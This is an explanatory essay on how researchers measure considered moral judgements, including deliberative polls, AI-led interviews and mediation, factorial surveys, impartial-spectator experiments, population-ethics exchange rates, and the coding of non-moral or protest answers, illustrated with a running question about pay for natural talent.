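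Because researchers assign people to groups at random, they can test for pressure by checking whether people in a "just" group moved one way and people in an "unjust" group moved the other. Fishkin and his co-authors have done this for 21 Deliberative Polls. They found that groups did not routinely become more alike or more extreme, and that the views of the more privileged members did not usually prevail. In a 2005 Colorado experiment that critics often cite, groups did become more extreme after discussing climate change and other issues, but they consisted of like-minded people and had neither balanced briefings nor panels of experts. Conformity is also an unlikely explanation when a minority view becomes the majority view, since pressure should usually favour the majority.

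Moderators can influence people without stating an opinion, for instance by asking one speaker to say more and thanking another. Training reduces this risk, but if each group keeps the same moderator throughout, researchers can't separate the moderator's influence from the other members' influence. They could rotate moderators between groups, or give some moderators a different script and see whether their groups' opinions diverge.

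Even if people change their answers after learning facts and hearing reasons, the new answers aren't necessarily better. Researchers can check whether factual beliefs are correct, but for moral ones they have to rely on indirect signs, such as less sensitivity to things that shouldn't matter. Organisers could test for this by asking the talent question in two wordings, before and after the event, with different people receiving each. If the gap between the wordings shrank from 12 points to 3, that would be evidence of better judgement, whichever way the average moved. If it stayed at 12, participants would be like the philosophers who were as easily influenced after reflecting as before.

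Defenders and critics can also both appeal to the return to old views. Critics will say that the weekend event produced the opinions, since they faded within a year. Defenders will reply that participants judged well while they had good information and heard both sides, and then went home to one-sided news and like-minded friends. Zaller's account of survey answers fits this reply, because it implies that people will answer differently once different considerations come to mind. But it also implies that people's answers at the end of the weekend depend on the material the organisers chose. Defenders therefore have to show that the choice of material was fair, as well as that opinions changed.

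### Interviews and discussions led by AI

Researchers can now use language models to question each respondent individually, as Kauppinen wanted, at a cost that suits a large survey. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that helps people work out what they mean by a value such as respect. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples among its neighbours' orchards, and explained in a few sentences whether it was behaving respectfully. The system then used a language model to guess what each person's answers depended on, such as whether the worker stayed on its own land, and to suggest other things to consider, such as whether it helped to pick up rubbish. People could revise their answers before the system asked about the cases that were hardest to predict.

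People's definitions of respect differed widely, and Blair and colleagues' system predicted their judgements of new cases more accurately than simpler methods did. Nine more people used it to describe how self-driving cars should handle ethical choices. The results show that such a dialogue can record a person's view in detail, but not whether the dialogue improved that view or how much of the view came from the model's suggestions.

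Studies using AI-led interviews have since become much larger. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude asked professionals about their use of AI at work. Most of the questions concerned experiences and hopes, which people can report without much deliberation. An interviewer that asks about justice has to probe people's answers without influencing them. This may be hard, judging by experiments published in *Nature* the same month, in which researchers instructed models to argue for a candidate in short conversations with voters. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about one and a half. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about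 ten points. A neutral interviewer would not be instructed to persuade, but it could still influence people by choosing which objections to raise.

AI can also mediate between people. An early example is Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the ones most likely to win broad support. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to converge. Participants never spoke to one another, which removed some kinds of group pressure. But the system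 selected statements for their predicted support, and people can support vague or mistaken statements.

People may also be reluctant to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. Those with a favourable view of AI minded less, so an AI-facilitated forum could attract an unrepresentative group, which would be a particular problem if the forum was about AI.

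An AI interviewer for the talent question could follow up each answer with a case that tests it. If a respondent says that a gifted surgeon deserves her income because she worked hard, the interviewer could describe an equally hard-working colleague with less talent and lower pay. If the respondent says that the surgeon was merely lucky, the interviewer could ask whether the hospital should pay her the same as a colleague who saves fewer patients. To measure how much the choice of case sways the final answer, researchers could vary the cases at random and ask some respondents only to explain their answer in more detail.

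## Asking about principles, cases or trade-offs

A respondent's answer to a general question may conflict with their answer about a specific case. Someone can say that nobody deserves to earn more through luck, and then say that a gifted singer deserves her fees. The respondent may have thought carefully about both answers. People draw on different beliefs when they judge a principle than when they judge a person, so the form of the question partly determines what a researcher finds.

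Researchers use four main forms, and each would suit the talent question.

| Form | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a principle | "People born with greater talent deserve to earn more." Do you agree? | Which general rules the respondent accepts |
| Judgement of a case | Beth was born with a better voice than Amy and earns more. Does she deserve it? | Everything she notices about Beth and Amy |
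| Judgement of many varied cases | How fair is the pay of each of these 20 singers? | How much weight she gives to talent, practice and so on |
| Choice as an impartial spectator | One of two workers earned $6 and the other nothing. How should they share it? | What she will do with other people's money |

A question about a principle covers many situations, but a respondent can agree with both a principle and its rival. Weinzierl asked people to divide the cost of a project between two people, then offered them two reasons for making the luckier one pay more. The first was that extra money does less good for someone who already has more, and the second was that the luckier person had gained more from the project. Sixty-three per cent accepted the first and 91 per cent the second, so at least 54 per cent accepted both. People who accept the same two principles can disagree when the principles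 conflict, because they weigh them differently.

### Genes in general and two jazz singers

Freiman and Nichols asked non-philosophers about talent and income, either in general terms or through a story. One group had to suppose that some people make more money "solely because they have genetic advantages". Another read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be jazz singers and practise equally hard. Beth's genes give her a better voice, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. A third read a similar story about two jugglers, Al and Bill. Everyone then rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

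| What people read | The advantaged deserve the extra money | It is fair that they get it |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Two singers | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| Two jugglers | 4.86 | 5.50 |

On average, people rejected the higher earnings when asked in general terms but accepted them for Beth and Bill. Each comparison involved only 32 people, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger, but all four differences were statistically significant.

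It is less clear that the difference comes from asking about named individuals. In the stories, Beth and Bill also practise as hard as their rivals and audiences prefer them, and both are reasons to think they deserve more. Someone who reads only about "genetic advantages" might picture a person who gets a better job because he is tall. A researcher could test this with a general statement that includes the missing details: "Some performers practise no harder than others but, because of their genes, perform better, attract bigger audiences and earn more." If people rated this about 4.6 as well, the details would explain the gap, and people's principles might not conflict with their judgements of cases.

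### Varying many cases at random

In a *factorial survey*, each respondent judges many short descriptions whose details the researcher varies at random. This shows which details affect people's judgements, which a single story cannot do. The American sociologists Peter Rossi and Guillermina Jasso used this method in the 1970s to study what people consider fair pay.

Suppose each description gives a singer's natural talent (ordinary or exceptional), weekly practice (10, 20, 30 or 40 hours) and monthly income (five amounts from $1,000 to $5,000). There are then 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 possible singers. Each respondent rates a random 20 of them from −5 (paid far too little) to +5 (paid far too much), where 0 means fairly paid. The researcher fits the equation

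R = a + b₁T + b₂H + b₃E + u + e

where R is the rating, T is 1 for exceptional talent and 0 otherwise, H is hours of practice and E is income in thousands of dollars. The term u stands for a respondent's general tendency to find singers overpaid or underpaid, and e for everything else, including slips. Talented people in real life may also practise more, which makes it hard to tell what people are rewarding. In the descriptions, talent and practice vary independently, so the researcher can separate their effects.

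With the invented estimates a = −1, b₁ = −0.4, b₂ = −0.05 and b₃ = 0.8, the researcher can calculate the income respondents consider fair, which is the income at which the rating is zero. For a singer of ordinary talent who practises 20 hours a week, the fair income is $2,500 a month. For an exceptionally talented singer who practises just as much, it is $3,000. Respondents accept a premium of $500 a month for natural talent, the same as for eight more hours of practice a week. If they thought that talent should make no difference, b₁ would be close to zero.

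The $500 is an average. Everyone might accept that premium, or half might accept $1,000 and the other half nothing. Because each person rates 20 singers, the researcher can estimate a rough equation for each person and see which is true. Boerstler and colleagues similarly estimated how much weight each participant gave to the features of kidney patients.

In *Deservingness of the Rich, Wealth Taxation, and the Paradox of Inheritance*, Baute, Bellani and Hecht (2025) showed 6,018 people in Germany descriptions of rich people whose wealth varied in amount, use and origin. Respondents thought larger fortunes were less deserved and supported taxing them more. A question about whether "the rich" deserve their money would not have revealed this, since respondents could have had different fortunes in mind.

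Factorial surveys can also reveal that respondents give weight to features they would say shouldn't matter. If the descriptions included the singer's sex, people might judge lower pay fair for women, though few would accept that as a principle. But the method can also exaggerate the importance of some features. A person who reads 20 nearly identical descriptions soon notices what changes from one to the next, and may start to respond to details she would have ignored in a single story.

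### Dividing other people's money

An *impartial spectator* decides how others are treated and neither gains nor loses from the decision. Economists use spectators because when people divide money between themselves and someone else, it is hard to tell selfishness from a view about fairness. The money is real, so a spectator's choice affects what someone else is paid.

Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, used this method with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, many of whom can expect to become managers. The researchers paid workers to encode text for five minutes and put them into pairs. In some pairs the worker who had encoded more won, and in others a coin flip decided the winner. The winner received $6 and the loser nothing. Each student then chose the final payments for three pairs, knowing that one of these decisions, picked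 at random, would count.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their payments, divided by the total. It is 0 if both get $3, 0.5 if they get $4.50 and $1.50, and 1 if the winner keeps everything.

| Gini coefficient | MBA students | Representative American samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip decided the winner | 0.43 | 0.29 |
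| Performance decided the winner | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Increase when redistribution wastes money | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The last row concerns pairs in which a coin flip decided the winner and the loser gained only 50 cents for every dollar the spectator took from the winner. Equalising meant taking $4 from the winner and leaving each with $2, so a third of the money was lost. The students became much less willing to equalise, whereas a representative sample hardly changed its choices.

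Preuss and colleagues conclude that future elites accept more inequality than the average American does. The evidence is mixed when luck decides the winner, because the figure of 0.29 pools four samples and the students differed significantly from only two of them. The difference in how people respond to waste is larger, but it comes from a comparison with one sample. Americans in that sample with household incomes above $100,000 also responded to waste, by 0.17, so the difference may be due more to income than to business school.

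Spectator experiments usually sort people into three types. Egalitarians remove an inequality whatever its cause, libertarians leave it in place, and meritocrats remove it after a coin flip but let the better performer in a contest keep more. Among the students, 10 per cent were egalitarians, 23 per cent libertarians and 23 per cent meritocrats. The other 44 per cent fitted none of the types, compared with about 19 per cent in the representative samples. These students took as long to decide as the rest and were no more likely to fail an attention check, so they were probably not choosing at random. Many gave the loser more after a coin flip than after a contest, but still left the lucky winner with more than the loser.

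A spectator may leave a lucky winner with more money because she is reluctant to take away what he already expects to receive, even if she doesn't think he deserves it. Weinzierl cites an experiment in which people were less likely to equalise random amounts if the recipients knew the outcome of the draw. Preuss and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the workers only their final payment and letting the students know that the workers would learn nothing else.

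These choices don't show how people judge inequality due to talent, because a worker who encodes more text may be naturally quicker or may have tried harder. *The Talent Paradox* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2026) describes a large American survey that asked about talent separately. Respondents accepted inequality due to talent more readily than inequality due to luck, even after the researchers adjusted for how much control respondents thought a person has over each. This finding challenges the view that natural talent is just another kind of luck, though it may only show that most people don't hold that view.

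Spectators also seem to pay little attention to why someone worked hard. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) asked Americans how much money workers deserved for their effort when unequal circumstances had discouraged some workers from working hard. Participants held workers responsible for their effort regardless of those circumstances. A respondent might similarly admire Beth's years of practice without considering that a less gifted girl would have had little reason to keep going.

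### What respondents see on the screen

The layout of a question can change the result even when the case and the task stay the same. In Weinzierl's survey, two people share the $18,000 cost of a project. A receives $60,000 from it and B receives $30,000, purely by luck. They end up equal, with $36,000 each, only if A pays the whole cost and gives B another $6,000.

| What respondents saw | Chose full equality | People |
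|---|---|---|
| Only what A and B would pay | 5% | 133 |
| Only what A and B would end up with | about 35% | 120 |
| A list of possible divisions, with both figures | just under 50% | 266 |

In the standard version, respondents saw both figures but had to type an amount for A to pay. The most common answer was $18,000, exactly the cost of the project. Some respondents may not have realised that A could pay more than that. The list made this obvious, but Weinzierl suspects that it also drew people towards simple options such as equal incomes, and that they thought less before choosing. His overall finding that more than three quarters of people stopped short of equality therefore partly reflects the format. But around half still stopped short of it when full equality was one of the listed options, so misunderstanding can't explain all of the finding.

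### Exchange rates between happiness and suffering

To study moral trade-offs, a researcher can ask how large a benefit would have to be to outweigh a fixed harm. For example, a survey can describe a world in which 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else is happy, and ask how many happy people there would have to be for the world's existence to be a good thing. A respondent who says 300 requires three happy people for each person who suffers. Her answer may depend on the kind of suffering she imagined, so the researcher should also ask about other kinds, and about happiness and suffering within one life. If the people who require the most happiness in one question also do so in the others, they probably have a general view about how bad suffering is.

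*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people compare populations that differ in size or happiness. In the first, participants considered a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They gave the percentage of happy people needed to make this world better than no world at all. An answer of p per cent implies an exchange rate of p/(100 − p) happy people for each unhappy one, so the average answer of about 76 per cent corresponds to roughly three to one.

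Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so a person who thinks that equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out could still demand more happiness. A later experiment therefore described mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average fell to 62 per cent, or about 1.6 to one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants said either 50 or 51. So a large minority gave suffering no extra weight, and the average was above 50 because others did.

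Other experiments in the series asked about adding one person to a world. Participants thought that adding a very happy person made the world better by about as much as adding a very unhappy person made it worse. This seems to conflict with the earlier results. It also counts against the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create a miserable person but neutral to create a happy one. Spears (2023), in *Reply to Aaron*, notes that people in his own survey who answered tricky arithmetic questions correctly were more likely to reject the Asymmetry. That may be because they thought more carefully, but people who are good at arithmetic can differ from others in many ways.

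### Objections to the exchange rates

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, asked two people to assess the study. According to Bruers, Treich and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, one rated it highly and the other was moderately favourable. The first evaluator, Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thinks that some of the results seem contradictory and that the study overlooks a possible explanation. As Reinstein describes it, participants only said when a world would be "overall positive". Someone might want a clear margin before calling a world good, and an equally clear margin before calling it bad. A person who calls a world good above 62 per cent happy and bad below 38 per cent weighs happiness and suffering equally. The study can't rule out this explanation because no participants answered the reverse question,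 which half of them should have answered.

The anonymous second evaluator objects to statements about what "people believe" that rest on an average of different moral positions. In an invented example, half the respondents answer 51 per cent and the other half 91 per cent. The average is 71 per cent, which implies an exchange rate of about 2.4 to one. But the first half have a rate of about one to one and the second half about ten to one, so nobody holds the average view. Converting the answers to rates before averaging them gives 5.6 to one instead.

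Some people have no finite rate. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which 14 people could press a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give others a minute of intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of people feeling the pleasure would be enough. A researcher cannot average such answers, but she can report the median and the share of people who refuse any trade. The objection applies more to Caviola and colleagues' summary of their own study than to their data, because they showed how the answers were spread when the feelings were equally intense and acknowledged that many people weighed happiness and suffering equally.

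The evaluator also doubted whether participants understood the numbers. In one experiment, participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 people at a level of 40. Total happiness is 240,000 in both cases, but only 47 per cent recognised that the totals were equal. Most preferred the smaller, happier population. Caviola and colleagues had already repeated the analysis with only the participants who answered every check correctly, and found the same pattern. This is a good reply to the suggestion that bad arithmetic produced the preference, but it doesn't show that those participants had a clear idea of what a total of 240,000 units of happiness would mean.

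In some of the experiments, the researchers also excluded people who rejected the experiment's assumptions. In one, 67 of 613 participants rejected the assumption that a life with more suffering than happiness is not worth living. They may have understood the question but believed that achievement or love can make an unhappy life worthwhile. The results were similar when the researchers included them, but a survey of moral judgements should report such a view instead of treating it as a failed check.

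### When a principle and a case disagree

The same experiment shows that one person can hold conflicting views. Participants compared a world of 1,000 people in extreme misery with the same world plus another 1,000 people who were slightly less miserable. On average they preferred the second world, apparently because its average happiness was higher. But when asked in general whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the average, they said on average that it was bad. Thirty-five per cent of participants contradicted themselves in this way, and 27 per cent did so in a version about happy people.

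A researcher could treat the general answer as the considered judgement. Freiman and Nichols point out that stories are more likely to stir emotions, which some philosophers think cloud moral judgement, and that their details may distract people from what matters. Respondents who have no particular singer in mind cannot favour one because they like her. On this view, most people in the study think the genetically advantaged don't deserve their extra money, but make an exception for Beth because they admire her.

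One reason to trust judgements about Beth is that people constantly decide what particular individuals deserve but rarely discuss desert in general. Adam Smith thought our moral feelings become faint when we consider virtue and vice in the abstract. Freiman and Nichols compare moral judgement with grammar. Many English speakers would accept a rule that a name must come before any pronoun that refers to it, but they also accept the sentence "Before he went to the dance, John greased his hair", which breaks the rule. Linguists trust the judgement of the sentence and reject the rule. Rawls himself compared the sense of justice to the sense of grammar, which suggests he should have given more weight to judgements about cases like Beth's, even though they conflict with his view of natural talent.

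The comparison with grammar is limited because a whole society can judge a case unjustly, whereas if all native speakers find a sentence acceptable, there is little doubt that it is grammatical. The argument from practice also covers only familiar kinds of cases. People have a lot of experience of paying singers and none of choosing between civilisations. In the comparison of miserable worlds, the general answer looks far more sensible than the preference for a world with twice as many people in misery. It therefore seems wrong to always favour principles or always favour cases.

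A third option is to show respondents their two answers and let them revise either one, both or neither. This is closest to reflective equilibrium, and it leaves the decision to the person whose view the researcher wants to know. There is little direct evidence on how well it works. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to think hard before comparing populations, and their answers moved slightly towards the general principle, but nobody pointed out the contradiction. In *Fallible but improvable*, people reduced the inconsistencies between similar cases more when they saw both cases on one screen. That is encouraging, but the study compared cases with each other, and a conflict between a case and a principle may be harder to notice or resolve.

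A test on the talent question could start with 400 people who reject the general statement about genetic advantages but say that Beth deserves her extra money. Half answer both questions again. The other half do the same after reading, "You gave these two answers. Some people think they conflict and others don't. Would you like to change anything?" The results below are invented.

| Second answers | Asked again | Shown both answers |
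|---|---|---|
| Changed only the general answer | 8% | 22% |
| Changed only the answer about Beth | 8% | 12% |
| Changed neither or both | 84% | 66% |

Of the people who saw both answers, 22 per cent gave up the principle, compared with 8 per cent of those who were only asked again. This suggests that people held the principle less firmly than their view of Beth. The four-point difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Without the group that was only asked again, the researcher would have counted ordinary changes of mind as the result of reflection. She should vary which answer appears first, since people may assume that the second is meant to correct the first.

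The people who change nothing should be asked why. Some may not want to admit a mistake. Others may see no conflict, because they think that nobody deserves to be born with a fine voice but that a singer deserves what her audience chooses to pay her. A survey would have counted them as opponents of higher pay for talent if it had asked only about the principle, and as supporters if it had asked only about Beth.

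## Separating moral judgements from other kinds of answer

A respondent can understand a moral question, think about it at length and still answer a different question. Of the four invented people who said that higher pay for talent is just, one was only describing how markets set wages. He gave a *non-normative answer*, an answer to a moral question that reports something other than a belief about what ought to be done or what is just. The table gives invented examples of the main kinds of non-normative answer, all in reply to "Is it just that people born with greater talent earn more?"

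| Kind of answer | Sample reply | Follow-up that might bring out a moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Yes. They'll always come out on top." | "Is it right that they do?" |
| Factual claim | "Yes. Employers make more money out of them." | "Is that a good enough reason to pay them more?" |
| Self-interest | "No. I'd have more if they had less." | "What would be just in a country where you don't live?" |
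| Perceived social expectation | "Yes. Everyone round here thinks so." | "Do you think they're right?" |
| Legal report | "Yes. There's no law against it." | "Could a law about pay be unjust?" |
| Expressive or partisan message | "No, and you can tell the government I said so." | "Would you say the same if your own party defended it?" |

The reply that nothing can be done about it raises problems of its own.

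### Replies that could be either

Suppose two people say, "Yes, it's just. Taxing talent would never work." One means that a special tax would drive surgeons abroad and harm patients, and that leaving an inequality alone is not unjust if the only remedy hurts the people it is meant to help. That is a moral reason, although it rests on a forecast. The other thinks talented people's higher pay is unfair, but is answering whether the government could do anything about it. An interviewer could ask both, "Is the present arrangement fair, or is it unfair but not worth trying to fix?"

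"They contribute more" is just as ambiguous. It could be a remark about productivity, or it could be part of a moral argument in which the respondent thought the principle, that people deserve to be paid for what they contribute, was too obvious to mention. Most moral arguments combine a fact with a principle, and people often leave the principle out. A researcher who treats every factual reply as non-normative will therefore discard many moral views. It is safer to ask a follow-up question.

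### Fixing the sense of the question

Some non-normative answers result from the question's wording, because "should" has several senses. "The train should be here by six" is a prediction, "you should keep your receipts" is usually advice about the listener's own interests, and "you should drive on the left" may report the law. If a survey asks whether talented people should earn more, respondents have to choose among these senses. An introduction could specify the moral one: "We want to know what you think is morally right. This may differ from what the law says, what most people think, what will probably happen or what would suit you best."

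The introduction could also mislead some respondents into thinking that they mustn't consider consequences at all. A researcher could show it to a random half of the sample and ask everyone the reasons for their answers. If it works, fewer people in that half than in the other should give a prediction or what the law says as their reason. She couldn't judge the introduction by the share who answer "just", because that share might move in either direction.

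The choice of moral word also matters. In *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure social norms, Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have asked what is "fair", what people "should do" and what is "appropriate", and that the word influences which norm they find. "Fair", for instance, may lead people to think of rewarding each person in proportion to what they contributed, even if they know that a norm of equal shares could also apply. O'Hara and his colleagues found only small differences between words such as "wrong" and "forbidden", but those words all condemn an act, while "fair" and "appropriate" may bring different standards to mind.

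### What I think and what others think

Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao devised a way to separate a person's own view from her *normative expectation*, her belief about what others think ought to be done. As Charness and colleagues describe it, participants learn about a game in which one person divides money with someone who has no say. They first answer yes or no to whether the divider should split the money about equally. Then they guess how many of the other participants said yes, and earn money if they guess correctly. They are not paid for the first answer, because there is nothing to check it against.

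A survey about higher earnings for talented people could ask, "Do you personally think it is just?" and then, "Out of 100 people taking this survey, how many do you think said it is just?" If 45 per cent said it was just but the average guess was 65, many people would be mistaken about each other's views, which researchers call *pluralistic ignorance*. A pollster who asked only what "people" think is just might have reported the 65 instead of the 45.

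The second question also lets respondents report what they think people around them believe, which may keep this out of their first answer. But Charness and colleagues recommend the method mainly for studying the gap between the two beliefs, and this gap doesn't show whether the first answer is sincere. Researchers also shouldn't discard respondents whose own view matches what they expect of others, because they may have learned that view from their neighbours and hold it sincerely.

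ALIGN's *Specific instruments to measure social norms* describes a study in Haryana, India, that went further. Researchers asked adolescents whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, whether people in their village thought so, and whether the community would oppose them if they disagreed. Finally, they asked whether the adolescents would encourage a sister or cousin to work after marriage if nobody objected. Someone who says yes but expects opposition may be keeping quiet about their view elsewhere, and perhaps in other surveys.

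### Social desirability and messages to the pollster

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) tested how much it distorts Bicchieri and Xiao's method. In one version of their experiment, third parties could punish respondents for the beliefs they reported, so some had a motive to lie about how money should be divided. The distortion was fairly small and not statistically significant. Exploratory analysis suggested that the bias depends on whether respondents realise they could gain by misreporting.

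This is mildly reassuring for the talent question, since few people would be ashamed of either answer. It is less reassuring for questions about race or sex, where respondents know without being told by a researcher which answer might lose them friends. Worry about what others think may also affect answers to questions about the nature of morality. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) examines how treating moral questions as objective or relative is connected with how a person is judged by others.

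Other respondents use their answers to communicate something besides what the question asks. *How We Do Things with Surveys* argues that survey answers are *speech acts*, meaning that people use them to do things as well as to report their beliefs. Respondents may cheer for their party, annoy a researcher they think is biased, or show what kind of person they are. In one of the paper's examples, a man crashes his car while rushing to vote and later tells a pollster that he voted. His answer is false, but it may convey his sense of civic duty better than a true answer would.

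The paper objects to treating all such answers as errors, which seems right for a study of political behaviour. But a partisan message is still poor evidence of what someone thinks is just. One possible remedy is to begin the survey by asking people which party they support and whether they want to tell politicians anything about pay, so that they have less need to use the justice question to send a partisan message. Researchers would have to test whether this works, because it could also put people in a more partisan mood.

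### Checking whether people understood

Misunderstood questions have been a particular problem for psychologists who study whether ordinary people think morality is objective. They usually describe two people who disagree about a moral issue and ask whether both could be right. If a respondent says yes, the researchers conclude that she doesn't regard the issue as objective. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most respondents don't interpret the question as the researchers intend. They cite a study in which 45 per cent of Americans said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be right. Many of them probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows, rather than that there is no fact of the matter.

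The Caesar question worked as a control, because the researchers knew how someone who understood the task should answer. A survey about justice could include a similar question, such as "Was it just that slaves received no wages?" Slavery was legal and widely accepted where it was practised, so a respondent who reports laws or customs might say yes, while almost anyone who gives a moral judgement will say no.

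In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to prevent misunderstanding by teaching participants the difference between moral judgements, such as "Eating meat is morally wrong", and claims about the nature of morality. Participants then had to state the difference and sort 14 sentences correctly. Those who made mistakes reread the explanation and tried again. The researchers excluded 55 of the 172 participants for failing attention checks, rushing, doing badly on the comprehension checks or giving irrelevant explanations. Of the 117 participants who remained, 97 per cent stated the difference correctly at the first attempt. But even after these exclusions, only 69 per cent of the online workers and 35 per cent of the students sorted every sentence correctly at first.

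The remaining participants denied that morality is objective in 77 per cent of their answers to general questions and 89 per cent of their answers about particular issues. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that the exclusions may have biased the sample and that the instructions may have affected people's views. Bush and Moss similarly worry that such training may reveal what people would think if they began to study philosophy instead of what they think now. This is less of a problem for a survey of considered judgements, which is meant to find out what people think once they understand the question. But the training must not favour one of the answers, and a survey that loses a third of its sample is unlikely to represent the public.

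### Asking why and coding the answers

An open question such as "Why do you say that?" can catch misunderstandings that the researcher didn't foresee. To turn the replies into data, she could proceed as follows:

1. Ask everyone for a reason, whichever answer they gave.
2. Before reading the replies, write rules for sorting them into moral, non-normative and unclear, with examples of each.
3. Have two raters sort all the replies separately. They should preferably hold different views on the question, since it is easy to find a reason confused when one disagrees with it.
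4. Measure how often the raters agree, and publish the figure with the rules.
5. Ask a follow-up question of anyone whose reply is unclear or seems non-normative.

Raters can agree often just by chance if most replies belong in one category. Researchers therefore use a statistic called Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C),

where A is the share of replies on which the raters agree and C is the share expected by chance. In an invented example, each rater puts 80 of 100 replies under "moral" and 20 under "non-normative", and they agree on 90. Two people who sorted at random in these proportions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the replies. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

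Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective, and sorted the replies themselves. One of them counted three people who gave the meaning philosophers intend, and the other counted none. By the first rater's count, 23 people gave something closer to the opposite. The two raters agreed on 91 per cent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.76, but they had discussed their disagreements, so these figures probably overstate how well two independent raters would agree.

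A high kappa means only that the raters apply the rules in the same way, and different rules can give very different results. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants why another person might disagree with them about a moral issue. They excluded only 7 of 102 replies because the participant had misinterpreted the disagreement. When Bush and Moss sorted 100 of the same replies, they judged that 41 per cent attributed the disagreement to different moral views, as Goodwin and Darley had intended. Another 44 per cent did not, and 15 per cent were unclear. One participant, for example, supposed that anyone who defended a bank robbery must have extreme circumstances in mind.

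Goodwin and Darley were probably too lenient, because a person who imagines a different robbery isn't disagreeing about the same act. But the 41 per cent comes from a single rater who was arguing that misunderstanding is common. A short reply may also leave out things the participant understood. The true rate of misunderstanding could be well above 7 per cent and still below 44.

Respondents may also give sincere moral reasons for a view they hold out of self-interest, and better coding can't remove this problem. A well-paid surgeon may support high pay because she benefits from it, then write sincerely about contribution and desert, and raters will class her answer as moral. Designs that make respondents impartial spectators deal with self-interest better, because they have nothing to gain from their answers.

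### Asking whether the issue is a moral one

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ask people about their *moral conviction*. Respondents say how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, and how closely it is connected with their sense of fundamental right and wrong, usually on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". People with stronger moral convictions on an issue want to keep a greater distance from those who disagree, even after the researchers allow for how extreme, important and certain their opinions are.

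Strength of moral conviction is a poor filter for moral judgements. Someone may judge the higher earnings of talented people slightly unfair but report little conviction because the matter doesn't trouble her much. Another person may have strong convictions about inequality but answer the same question with a prediction. Keeping only the high scorers would show what the people with the strongest convictions think. It would be better to keep everyone and report whether those with strong convictions answer differently.

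### Protest answers in environmental valuation

Environmental economists have long filtered out answers they consider invalid. In *contingent valuation*, they ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner lake. Some people who clearly value the lake refuse to pay anything. Economists call these refusals *protest answers* and often remove them. *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) reports that a review of 157 studies found an average of 18 per cent protest answers, with a high of 59 per cent in one study.

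Frey and Pirscher asked 1,335 people in Germany, most of them from a university mailing list, how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better. One question was about eggs from farms that raise male chicks instead of killing them on their first day. People then chose a reason for the amount they had stated. The table shows some of the reasons and whether the researchers, following earlier studies, classed them as protests.

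| Reason | Share of all answers | Protest? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare is a moral matter that money can't regulate | 8.1% | Yes |
| The government should deal with it | 5.2% | Yes |
| The question is too difficult, or I need more information | 3.9% | Yes |
| I can expect animal welfare and shouldn't have to pay for it | 1.0% | Yes |
| I guessed the number, or had no special reason | 3.8% | No |
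| Animal welfare matters, and I want to contribute my fair share | 57.3% | No |

An analyst who dropped the protest answers would remove people with a moral objection to the question and keep people who had guessed. This is odd even when the aim is to estimate a price, and in a survey of moral judgements it would exclude the wrong people. Frey and Pirscher conclude that many protesters have moral reasons and that most aren't confused.

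The number of protesters also depends heavily on the definition. Protesters make up 8.7 per cent of the sample if they must both give a protest reason and refuse to pay, and 32.3 per cent if a protest reason is enough, whatever the amount they would pay. Here the choice of definition had little effect on the average amount. People would pay an extra 0.97 euros for the eggs if everyone is counted, and 1.01 or 1.02 euros without the protesters, depending on the definition.

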